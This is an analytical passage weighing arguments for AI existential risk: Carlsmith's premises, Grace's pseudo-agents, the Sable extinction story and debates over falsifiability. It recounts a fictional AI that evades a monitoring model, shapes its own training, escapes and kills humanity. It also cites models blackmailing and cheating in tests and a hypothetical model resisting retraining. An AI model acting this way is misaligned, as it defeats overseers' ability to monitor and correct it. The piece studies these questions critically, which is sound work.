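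A defender of premise 4 could also reply that real goals have more structure than Gallow's random desires. In his model, knowing how much Sia likes a world with a million paperclips doesn't help us predict how much she would like one with a million and one. A machine whose goal is simply to get more of something, whether paperclips or company revenue, has a use for resources in almost any situation. This is a good reply, but the defender can then no longer claim to know what a superintelligence would do while knowing nothing about its goals, and has to show that training produces goals of this kind.

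Other philosophers object to different parts of the premise. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require goal preservation, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow finds most plausible. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom first needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal.

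### Pursuing a goal without maximising anything

Both proofs concern agents that always choose the best available action, and Gallow's Sia is also such an agent. Premise 2 requires a real machine to do something close to this. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agents" for machines that push towards a goal without consistently maximising anything. Perfect maximisation would take an impossible amount of computing, so every physical agent, including a person, is a pseudo-agent to some degree.

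The machines that matter for the argument are what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which make an outcome much more likely but don't search for new ways to reach it or try to make themselves more consistent. Her example is a household robot that follows a huge number of rules, such as moving north if it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for a strange new way to make it tidier. At the other extreme, she imagines a thermostat that would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees.

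People who expect machines to move towards that extreme often say customers will pay for it, because a machine that pursues a goal by itself needs less supervision. Grace replies that customers will also pay to avoid nasty surprises. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. If maximisers are as dangerous as the argument claims, the most profitable machine may be some way short of one.

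Others argue that an inconsistent machine would notice its inconsistencies and correct them. Grace gives an example in which this fails. A machine prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its ranking of oranges and pears is inconsistent and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace accepts that most corrections would probably help more than this one, but she argues that nobody has shown that the pressure towards consistency is strong enough to matter in time.

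*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues from experience that language models don't appear to maximise anything, and that their goals come out roughly human because they learn by imitating human text. The article says it is hard to imagine Claude-4 or GPT-5 obsessively recounting the paperclips it has fetched for a user. It says this "seems to refute the concerns around instrumental convergence", but that claim is too strong. The models' behaviour is evidence against premise 2 for the models observed, but premise 4 could still hold for a system that did pursue a goal consistently.

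Their evidence is also a general impression of how models behave in conversation, and they qualify it themselves. Reasoning models go through a second stage of training that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check. This resembles the training of the game-playing program AlphaZero, which found strategies no person would have imitated. The AI Frontiers writers warn that such training could pull models away from human-like goals, and developers have since relied on it much more.

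Grace described two ways the world might look if she was right. In one, customers mostly want systems like GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything. That no longer fits very well, because companies now sell agents for long tasks. In the other, many systems try to make money or direct traffic, but only in the ways people would expect of somebody in that job. This is still possible, although the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did not behave much like household robots that follow fixed rules. But an agent can find an unexpected route in one task without pursuing the same goal across many tasks. Researchers could test for such a goal by offering a model the same choice in many settings and counting how often its answers fit a single ranking.

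### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues for concern about AI without telling a story. He compares building agents much more intelligent than people to playing with fire, and he discusses the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which he calls "suggestive, but far from airtight". But his six premises don't depend on either comparison.

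They concern what he calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand reasonably well what they could do by gaining power over people. He avoids assuming that they maximise anything, so Grace's point about pseudo-agents weakens his argument less than it weakens the paperclip story. He also relies less than some earlier writers on a sudden leap in ability or a single dominant machine.

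Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and the last column multiplies them as it goes.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% |
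| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of humanity's future. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, without saying which premises he had changed.

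Premises 2 to 5 add steps that the paperclip story leaves out. Somebody has to want the dangerous system and decide to use it, and then everyone has to fail to correct the problem. Carlsmith gave premise 4 only 65 per cent, partly because he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his premises to narrower claims, such as that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. It is easier to look for evidence on these narrower claims.

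The conditions matter when anyone multiplies the numbers. The probability of premise 5 assumes that power-seeking machines have already done a trillion dollars of damage. A reader who ignores that assumption may give the premise 2 per cent, because the loss of all human power seems far-fetched. That reader will count the same doubt several times and get a product that is much too low.

The product can also be too low for other reasons. People rarely give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to reduce the product. Carlsmith checked for this with a three-premise version, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent, though he admits that he was used to his original numbers by then. A catastrophe could happen even if one of the six premises is false, so he treats the product as a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. He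 also worries that the product may be too high, because the argument describes "a very specific way things could go" and because most of the people he discusses it with already share his concern.

Small changes in the probabilities change the product a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12 per cent, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.8 per cent. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave results from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent. He warns readers to treat the numbers as very tentative and says that the premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market.

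A reader in 2026 who thinks companies will certainly build APS systems, and already have every incentive to, can set the first two probabilities to 100 per cent. With Carlsmith's original numbers for everything else, the product is then 9.9 per cent. Premise 3, which is about how hard it is to build a safe system, leaves more room for disagreement. With Carlsmith's original numbers for all the other premises, setting it to 10 per cent gives a product of 1.3 per cent, and setting it to 90 per cent gives 11.6 per cent.

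## Find which details of an extinction story carry its conclusion

In a comment on LessWrong, Yudkowsky explained which details of his squiggle scenario mattered. His conclusion depends on the objects being worthless, even to someone with very broad ideas about what is valuable. He would conclude the same thing whatever their size, even if they were giant mechanical clocks or nickel squiggles as big as a solar system.

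Yudkowsky did have a reason to expect small squiggles. A machine that scores one point per object gets the most points by making each object as small as it can be and still count. Another commenter asked for the odds that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value such things. Yudkowsky suggested 1 to 3, or one chance in four, but said he had never considered the question before that day and could be off by one or two orders of magnitude either way. If the odds are off by up to a factor of a hundred, the chance could be anything from 0.3 to 97 per cent. That uncertainty didn't weaken his argument, because nothing else in it depended on the answer.

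Whether a detail is necessary depends on the conclusion it supports. Suppose a machine takes the earth apart to fill the universe with happy alien minds. Everyone still dies, so the prediction of extinction doesn't require the machine's products to be worthless. Yudkowsky needs them to be worthless for a further conclusion, that nothing of value would replace us.

### Change one detail at a time

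To find out what a story's conclusion depends on:

1. Write the conclusion in one sentence.
2. List the details, including any that the author mentions only in passing.
3. Replace one detail with a realistic alternative, keep the rest, and ask whether the conclusion still follows.
4. If it does, ask what is now doing the job that the old detail did.

Step 3 requires a reason why the new version would lead to the same ending. It isn't enough that the author could still write that ending.

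Step 4 is needed because changing details one at a time can be misleading. Suppose a burglar in a story finds a house with two unlocked doors. If you lock either door, he uses the other, so neither seems to matter, but he can't get in if you lock both. The break-in depends on at least one door being unlocked. Escape routes and sources of money often work like this in stories about AI.

*Burdensome Details*, an essay by Yudkowsky, offers a good question for step 2. When a futurist describes an arms race that starts with China, how does the futurist know it will be China? If the only answer is that the story needed a country, the detail should be replaceable.

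### The story of Sable

The middle third of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is a fictional account of human extinction. Scott Alexander summarises it in a review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. AI in Context's "Differences between the Sable scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a video version" quotes many of the key passages.

A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable. Sable has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more machines it runs on. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to solve hard mathematical problems. The company has trained Sable not to escape and uses a smaller AI to watch it, but Sable's thinking drifts into concepts that the safeguards don't recognise, and it decides to get free. (It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, the problem for which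 Minsky's machine used up the earth, but it keeps quiet to avoid attention.)

Sable influences its own later training so that the weaker version Galvanic sells to the public will share its aims. Copies of that version cooperate to get an unmonitored Sable running elsewhere, which gathers money and human helpers and holds back rival AI projects. It still needs people to keep the power on, so it doesn't kill everyone yet. It causes a pandemic, and people give AI more and more computing power and responsibility to cope. Eventually Sable makes itself superintelligent and no longer needs anyone. People die, either because it kills them or as a side effect of its industry.

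The table tests the conclusion that everyone dies.

| Detail | Replacement | Does everyone still die? |
|---|---|---|
| Sable reasons in strings of numbers | It reasons in words | Yes, if it can still hide its plans |
| It improves when it runs on more machines | Some other advance makes it equally capable | Yes |
| Galvanic is careful | Galvanic is reckless | Yes, and more easily |
| A pandemic makes people rely on AI | They rely on it because it is profitable | Yes |
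| One AI is far ahead | Several are about equally capable | Only if none of the others protects people |
| Sable's aims leave out human survival | It cares enough about people to let them live | No |
| It pursues its aims for a long time | It drops them when a task is finished | No |
| It can defeat any attempt to stop it | Somebody can switch it off | No |
| It can eventually run its own power stations and factories | It always needs human workers | No, although people might still lose control |

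The upper rows contain most of the story's plot details, and the lower rows contain most of the premises of the paperclip argument. The last row is an addition, included because losing control to a machine that needs workers would be terrible but wouldn't be extinction.

The video makers tried a version of this test on a real audience. *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) describes how *AI in Context*, a video series from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the story. The makers had 40 minutes and wanted a Sable more like current language models. Their Sable reasons in words and works as many separate copies instead of one huge mind. It adjusts its own weights, the numbers learned in training, whereas the book's Sable shapes its training from within. None of the changes they list affects the ending. They conclude that a dangerous situation may require only more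 capable versions of existing AI, not a major new kind.

The retelling shows that a coherent story doesn't need the book's three technical inventions. It is weaker evidence about what would really happen, because the people who changed the details also kept the ending. 80,000 Hours also lists a source on the video's realism under the heading "Single run that yielded huge progress", which suggests that the retelling still relies on a sudden jump in ability, as the book did through one of its inventions.

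### What the authors claim for the story

In *One Extinction Scenario*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story "isn't a prediction", and that after a few plausible choices, any particular path becomes very unlikely. But they think the outcome is easier to predict than the path, because many paths lead to it.

Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes the book's introduction, which explains this with a lottery ticket. Nobody knows which numbers you will pick or which will come up, but it is easy to predict that you won't win. Likewise, nobody can follow the molecules of an ice cube in hot water, but everybody knows it will melt. These are good examples of easy predictions about complicated processes, but we know why they are easy. We can count the losing tickets, and we have often seen ice melt. Nobody can count the possible futures of AI, so the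 book needs an argument that most of them end the same way.

*Why did you pick this setup?* says that ten stories, or a hundred, would have been more convincing than one, but there was no room for them. It says the story is set in the near future because that was easier to write, and it suggests three other ways to begin.

- A breakthrough in memory or learning produces AIs that are far more generally intelligent than earlier ones.
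- Progress stalls for years and people say the bubble has burst, until researchers eventually find a better algorithm.
- There is never a breakthrough. AI spreads gradually through the economy while people patch its faults, and on an ordinary Tuesday the AIs become able to push humanity aside if they try.

*Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that if the company were reckless, readers might think the AI succeeded only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. The authors think real companies would probably take less care than Galvanic does. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* says they could have left out the long middle of the story by having Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

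They also vary the escape routes. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* considers a world where governments have secured the internet and the laboratories that make DNA. It argues that nobody could block every channel, because a superintelligence would find another, perhaps by starting a religion, and could use any channel meant for doing good to do harm as well.

This is persuasive about a superintelligence, but Sable isn't one for most of the story. It holds back from fully improving itself because it isn't sure its successor would share its aims. During that period it is weaker and still needs people, so good security might stop it. A defender of the story can answer that the middle phase is optional, but that answer assumes an AI that becomes superintelligent before anyone can react. This is a stronger assumption than the one the story illustrates.

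The disclaimer also covers less than it appears to. In the short answers on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the authors call the ending their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible" and say they included only one AI as smart as Sable partly because this is realistic. The pandemic is an illustration, but a critic who disputes the ending or the lack of rivals is disputing something the authors believe.

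They also invite unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed story, and they find that optimistic ones usually make the AI too weak or too easy to align. This is helpful because it identifies two premises they can't replace, that the AI is powerful and that it is hard to align.

### Adding up the routes

The difference between predicting a route and predicting an endpoint is easier to see with numbers. All the numbers in this example are invented.

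Suppose that a story involves ten plot choices, and that each has a 70 per cent chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole story is right is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03, or about 3 per cent.

A sceptic might stop there. But now suppose that there are ten separate routes to the same disaster, each with a 10 per cent chance, and that they are independent, so that learning that one has failed tells you nothing about the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

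1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or about 65 per cent.

The disaster is more likely than not, even though each route to it is improbable. This is the meaning of the claim that the endpoint is easier to predict than the path.

The routes in AI stories are rarely independent, however. A stolen copy, a religion and a pandemic all require an AI that wants to get rid of human control and can beat the people who resist. Suppose that there is a 30 per cent chance that this shared premise is true, that each route has a 10 per cent chance if it is, and that none can succeed if it isn't. The total is then

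0.3 × 0.65 ≈ 0.20, or about 20 per cent.

| Shared premise | Number of routes | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 20% |
| 30% | 20 | 26% |
| 30% | Unlimited | 30% |
| 60% | 10 | 39% |
| 5% | 10 | 3% |

Doubling the probability of the shared premise doubles the total, while doubling the number of routes adds only six or seven percentage points. More routes alone can never raise the total above 30 per cent. So once readers have heard a few routes, an author who wants to change their minds would do better to argue for the premise than to add more routes.

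A long list of routes can also mislead by itself. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that small errors add up when you combine many alternatives. If ten independent routes each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one happens is 65 per cent, but if the true chance of each is 5 per cent, the total falls to 40 per cent.

### Why details make a story convincing

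In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether added detail makes an event seem more likely. They questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul and published the results in 1983.

One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of US-Soviet relations that year. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because it includes the suspension. Yet the average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.47 per cent for the combination, more than three times the 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

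Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect among 245 Canadian students. On average, one group put the chance of a North American flood drowning more than a thousand people at 2.2 per cent, while another put the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 per cent.

Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded some forecasters of a real danger that the others had overlooked, and so improved their estimates. Tversky and Kahneman agreed that scenarios can be useful in this way. But a good reminder should also raise the estimate for the suspension alone, because the longer story can't be more probable than the shorter one.

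The wording of the question also matters. In another of their problems, 65 per cent of students said a higher percentage of men were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at all. When the researchers asked how many out of 100 men fitted each description, only 25 per cent made the mistake. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, describes how the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that many such biases can disappear if people think in frequencies. Whether or not he is right in general, a reader of the Sable story might find it useful to imagine 100 futures in which somebody builds such a machine, and estimate in how many everyone dies and in how many everyone dies after a pandemic like the one in the book. The second number can't be larger than the first.

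Tversky and Kahneman also noticed a bias that supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. People tend to think that an outcome requiring a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, is more probable than an equally probable outcome that could happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A reader may therefore overestimate the probability of Sable's particular route and still underestimate the probability that a company's safety plan will fail somehow.

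### Fiction as evidence

Yudkowsky warned against this use of stories long before he wrote one. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that people who heard about advanced AI immediately brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. He thought they treated the films as historical cases, even though they didn't believe them. They would ask "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if it had happened on another planet.

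His main objection is that stories don't use probability distributions. An author can make a character ignorant but can't write "I don't know" in place of the next event. His example is a hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent, and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45 per cent. Nobody would read a novel like that, so the novelist chooses one weapon, and readers forget that the novelist had to choose.

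Starting from a film also means picking one possibility out of very many without evidence. Yudkowsky compares *The Matrix* to a claim that requires 100 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. He thinks about 98 of those bits are needed to make the claim worth considering, so someone who begins by asking whether the future will resemble the film has skipped nearly all the evidence the claim requires.

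Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake when someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent. He protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the character was fictional and had never had any.

The same warning applies to Sable. It escaped despite Galvanic's safeguards because Yudkowsky and Soares decided that it would, so its escape doesn't show that safeguards are useless. Making the company careful helps readers understand their claim that precautions like these would fail against such a machine, but it adds no evidence for it. They seem to accept this, since they say that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book. They also say that some people find the danger "a lot more real" when they picture a particular path, and the Istanbul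 experiment is a good reason to distrust that feeling.

### Splitting a claim into too many stages

A reader who has learned to distrust detail can make the opposite mistake, which Yudkowsky calls the multiple stage fallacy. The reader divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities, and concludes that the event will almost certainly not happen.

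Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at most a 50 per cent chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 75 per cent.

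Unlikely things sometimes happen, so Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2 per cent was too low. The figures for the last two stages look more clearly wrong. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start, which is hard to allow for in advance. One of the stages also turned out to be unnecessary, since Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention. Arbital adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

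Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning this way, which goes too far. Multiplying is correct if every stage is necessary and the probabilities are conditional, like Carlsmith's. Yudkowsky called one of Jeff Kaufman's estimates, of the chance of reviving people whose bodies have been frozen, a "ridiculous and egregious example". In his response, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agrees that the method can be misused, but so can most methods.

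Varying the details shows which stages are necessary. If everyone could still die without the pandemic, a reader estimating the probability of extinction shouldn't multiply by the probability of a pandemic. The reader should include the probability that the AI can overcome human resistance, because every version of the story requires this. A sceptic who multiplies the probabilities of ten plot choices and gets 3 per cent has estimated the chance of Sable's particular route, which *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already treats as unlikely.

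### Reviewers on the shared premises

Most of the story's details are replaceable, so the book's case depends on how well it argues for the rest. Several reviewers found these arguments thin. Transformer's *Book Review* says the book makes "too many insufficiently-justified assumptions". The journalist James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, says it never explains how anyone would come to build an AI like that, why every safeguard is bound to fail, or why the AI would have to kill us. A review in Lawfare says the book leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

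Alexander says that the book spends most of its effort on why an AI would end up with the wrong goals, and that it explains this remarkably well. But he objects to the improvement that Sable gets from running on more machines. He doesn't find this especially implausible, but he thinks it changes the story from many AIs improving over years to a single AI suddenly becoming dangerous. If the authors think this is likely, he argues, it is their main disagreement with everyone else and they should defend it. If they don't, he can't see why they included it, except to rig the scenario in their favour. The third of their three other openings has no sudden breakthrough, which partly answers his objection.

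Transformer's most specific complaint is about the step from strange goals to extinction. The reviewer points out that humans keep monkeys around, although eliminating them might serve our aims better. A reader replied that the book's website discusses a similar case, and that human activity endangers more than half of primate species because people want the timber and farmland more than the monkeys. This is a good answer to the idea that indifference is harmless, but most of those species still exist, so the comparison is better support for terrible losses than for the death of everyone. The argument for extinction also requires an AI that uses nearly everything or sees surviving humans as a threat.

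The most useful dispute is about whether the extinction scenario requires AI to improve suddenly. In *More Was Possible*, Collier considers a rapid leap from subhuman to superhuman AI central to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and finds it remarkable that the book barely defends one. She reports that Yudkowsky says his arguments don't depend on such a leap, and she disagrees. In an earlier version of her review, quoted in Max Harms's *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she called an intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows". She conceded in a comment on Harms's reply that her most extreme wording was inaccurate. She now claims that the scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI as general as a human mind and the systems before it.

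Changing this detail shows where Collier and the authors disagree. In the version with the ordinary Tuesday, AI improves gradually, but there is still a first day on which the AIs could win, so the authors can still say that humanity gets only one try at the real test. Collier argues that if the AIs on Tuesday are much like those on Monday, people will have learned a lot from Monday's. The authors could reply that an AI which knew it would lose on Monday had a reason to behave well until Tuesday. So the argument may work without a sudden leap, as long as good behaviour in weaker systems is weak evidence of how stronger ones will behave. Researchers can investigate that, at least in part, and the book should have given it more space.

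A thin argument for a premise doesn't make the premise false, but Yudkowsky and Soares need their premises to be almost certain. Alexander puts their probability that AI will wipe out humanity at around 95 to 99 per cent. If three shared premises all have to be true, reaching even 95 per cent overall requires each to have a probability of about 98 per cent, given the ones before it. A reader who found each of them 80 per cent likely would end up at 51 per cent. That would be alarming and would justify a great deal of caution, but it is a weaker claim than the one in the title.

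## Ask what observation would count against the scenario

The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends heavily on what training does to an AI's goals. Companies train AI systems all the time, so it is reasonable to ask how today's systems would behave if Yudkowsky and Soares were right, and how that behavior would differ if they were wrong. In their November 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares don't answer this in the book.

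Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, the simulated tasks used to train AI systems. They begin by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They therefore have a stake in the answer, as Altman does with Worldcoin, but readers can check most of their objections themselves.

### What the Mechanize essay objects to

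Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses parables where it needs evidence. In the chapter with the main argument for misalignment, they count roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching the earth and over 1,400 words about a fictional AI called Mink, but effectively no research on real models. When Yudkowsky and Soares consider the objection that AI may improve slowly, they compare AI to dragons, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing slowly would make one safer.

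The book's argument about training relies on a comparison with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares think predicting what an AI will want after training is as hard as it would have been to predict from natural selection that people would enjoy ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can only change genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the method that trains AI models, adjusts every number in the network directly. They compare training to a person's upbringing. Someone who grows up where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will very probably agree, so "you do get what you train for."

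This comparison is better in some ways but doesn't settle the matter. One LessWrong reader replied that fine control over the numbers doesn't help if many different goals fit the same training examples.

Barnett and colleagues say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they ask for predictions about earlier systems. Without any, they say, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that in practice nothing could refute it.

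In their online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares offer as evidence six kinds of misbehaviour that they attribute to "alien drives". For example, Claude models blackmailed people in tests and cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok called itself MechaHitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are recognisably human (Hitler, for instance, was a real person). They add that such behaviour is rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, are not wildly antisemitic.

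They also reject the claim that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. They note that engineers made cars and planes safer by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it, and that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in the same way. They expect a long middle stage in which AIs are like Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which can't take over the world. People would have that time to find and correct mistakes.

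Barnett and colleagues also write that the theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, but that this rarely if ever happens. This is hard to reconcile with calling the theory unfalsifiable. Their real complaint seems to be about how Yudkowsky and Soares defend the theory, by always finding a way to make new evidence fit. Someone else could hold the same theory and let evidence count against it.

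### Replies to the essay

Several readers replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum. One argued that much of the case for concern has to rest on logic, because some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. In this reader's view, if a person can already work out how an AI might deceive its trainers, we have reason to worry about AIs that could work it out too. The same reader complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in a test, people dismiss it as artificial.

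Some correct claims are hard to test early. Nobody could find out whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere by igniting a little of it, but physicists could measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and eventually they did. Researchers can also examine parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument separately, especially its premises about training. The reply is a good defence of the claim that AI could turn out this way, but not of the claim that it almost certainly will, because a logical argument can't make its conclusion more certain than its premises.

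Others replied that the essay's evidence concerns the wrong systems, because Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about the first AI that is too strong to correct, and GPT-5 wasn't one. That AI could still arrive after a long middle stage, as in the version of their story with the ordinary Tuesday. How much people learn before then depends on whether fixes last. If methods that make one generation of models behave well keep working on the next, more capable one, that favours Barnett and colleagues, whereas having to start again each time favours Yudkowsky and Soares.

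Another reader on the forum called the argument about alien preferences a red herring, because a single superintelligent human would be dangerous too. The reader is probably right about the danger. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should accept AIs that are morally similar. This is less comforting than it sounds, because one of their examples of human behaviour is Hitler. But the forum reader's objection gives up a premise of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Someone who says that ordinary selfishness would be enough to make an AI dangerous has a different theory, with different predictions.

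### The dog in the burning room

The LessWrong post *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* suggested that OpenAI could make a public, testable claim about its ability to control its AI, so that nobody could deny a failure. A commenter, 1a3orn, replied that people worried about AI could let others test their theories without waiting for OpenAI, by making surprising predictions about something other than everyone dying.

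Another participant answered with a meme about a dog in a burning room. One person predicts that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and the dog will eventually burn to death. If a second person expects the fire to go out, the two will soon learn who is right. But if the second person agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will survive anyway, both expect to see the same things until the end, and neither can use the heat as evidence against the other. The participant concluded that falsifiability is symmetric, so if one prediction can't be tested against a rival, the rival can't be tested against it either.

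A critic in the discussion thought that other prophecies made better comparisons. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the earth can also predict where it will appear in the sky beforehand. We would expect a prophet of supernatural doom to perform a miracle before we believed the prophecy. The participant who had brought up the dog agreed that the choice of comparison was the central issue. The dog example is persuasive largely because everybody already knows what fire does to dogs, and we have no such experience of superintelligence.

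The argument resumed in 2024, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* at the end of May (MIRI, 2024). In the LessWrong discussion of the post, Barnett complained that MIRI's researchers rarely predicted anything new that would happen before the disaster. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who describes his own views as similar to MIRI's but less extreme, asked whether Barnett would say the same about him. Barnett said no, because Kokotajlo had often made detailed predictions about the next several years.

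The two then talked in person, and Kokotajlo posted a summary of his position. He called falsifiability "a symmetric two-place relation", meaning that no theory is unfalsifiable by itself. We can only say that two theories make the same predictions, in which case they are equally untested. Someone who rejects one of them should say they find it less plausible for other reasons and don't expect evidence to change this. Kokotajlo still thinks it is useful to track where theories differ, ideally precisely enough to bet on, and to notice when people such as fortune-tellers make that harder.

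A commenter objected that some theories are harder to refute than their rivals. For example, Jesus returning tomorrow would refute the theory that he will never return, but the theory that he will return someday would survive if he didn't. Kokotajlo answered that anyone who expects a return presumably thinks there is a small chance it will happen tomorrow, so each day without one is slight evidence against the theory, and that evidence would add up over enough days.

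The commenter's other example was a theory that the sky could be green or not green. This theory is unfalsifiable by the usual definition, because no observation would contradict it. Kokotajlo's definition depends instead on whether an observation would make us more confident in one theory than another, and by that standard an observation can count against a vague theory. Suppose the vague theory gives green and blue equal chances, a rival theory predicts a blue sky with certainty, and you start out giving each theory a 50% chance of being true. After you see a blue sky, you should give the vague theory only a one in three chance.

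Kokotajlo is right that when two theories make the same predictions, checking those predictions can't favor either theory, but Barnett is also right that a theory shouldn't get full credit for results it allowed but didn't predict. Barnett can also fairly ask for predictions about what happens before the endpoint. As another participant in the 2024 discussion pointed out, people who predict the climate of 2100 don't have to predict tomorrow's weather, but they nearly always say something about 2040 and 2070.

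### How far an observation should move a belief

Most evidence about AI is too weak to falsify a theory outright. It is more useful to ask how probable an observation would be if the theory were true, and how probable it would be if a rival were true, than to ask whether the theory is falsifiable. These two probabilities are called likelihoods.

Suppose a reader gives an alarming theory of AI goals a 20 per cent chance of being true and a single, more reassuring rival an 80 per cent chance. In 100 imagined worlds, the alarming theory would be true in 20 and the rival in 80. The observations and numbers here are invented.

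- A new model cheats on some coding tasks. The alarming theory makes this 90 per cent likely, but the rival makes it 80 per cent likely. It happens in 18 of the 20 worlds and in 64 of the 80. Of the 82 worlds where it happens, the alarming theory is true in 18, or about 22 per cent.
- A new model secretly resists retraining, although nothing in its training rewarded this. The alarming theory makes this 60 per cent likely, and the rival makes it 10 per cent likely. It happens in 12 of the 20 worlds and in 8 of the 80. The alarming theory is true in 12 of those 20 worlds, or 60 per cent.

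The alarming theory predicted the cheating more confidently than the resistance, but the cheating hardly matters because the rival predicted it too.

On the same numbers, belief in the alarming theory should fall to about 11 per cent if the model doesn't cheat, and to 10 per cent if it doesn't resist retraining. In the first example, the reader would therefore learn much more from the absence of cheating than from its presence. In the 2024 discussion, a commenter called TurnTrout made the related point that if observations have made MIRI more confident, different observations would have made it less confident, so its theory was open to testing all along. Someone replied that mathematicians learn things without observing anything. TurnTrout agreed that this was possible, but had been talking only about empirical evidence.

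Readers can ask of any list of incidents whether the author would have been less confident if none of them had happened. One LessWrong reader was fairly sure that Yudkowsky and Soares would not have changed their minds if their six examples had never existed. If that is right, the examples aren't evidence to Yudkowsky and Soares, although they may still be evidence to someone else.

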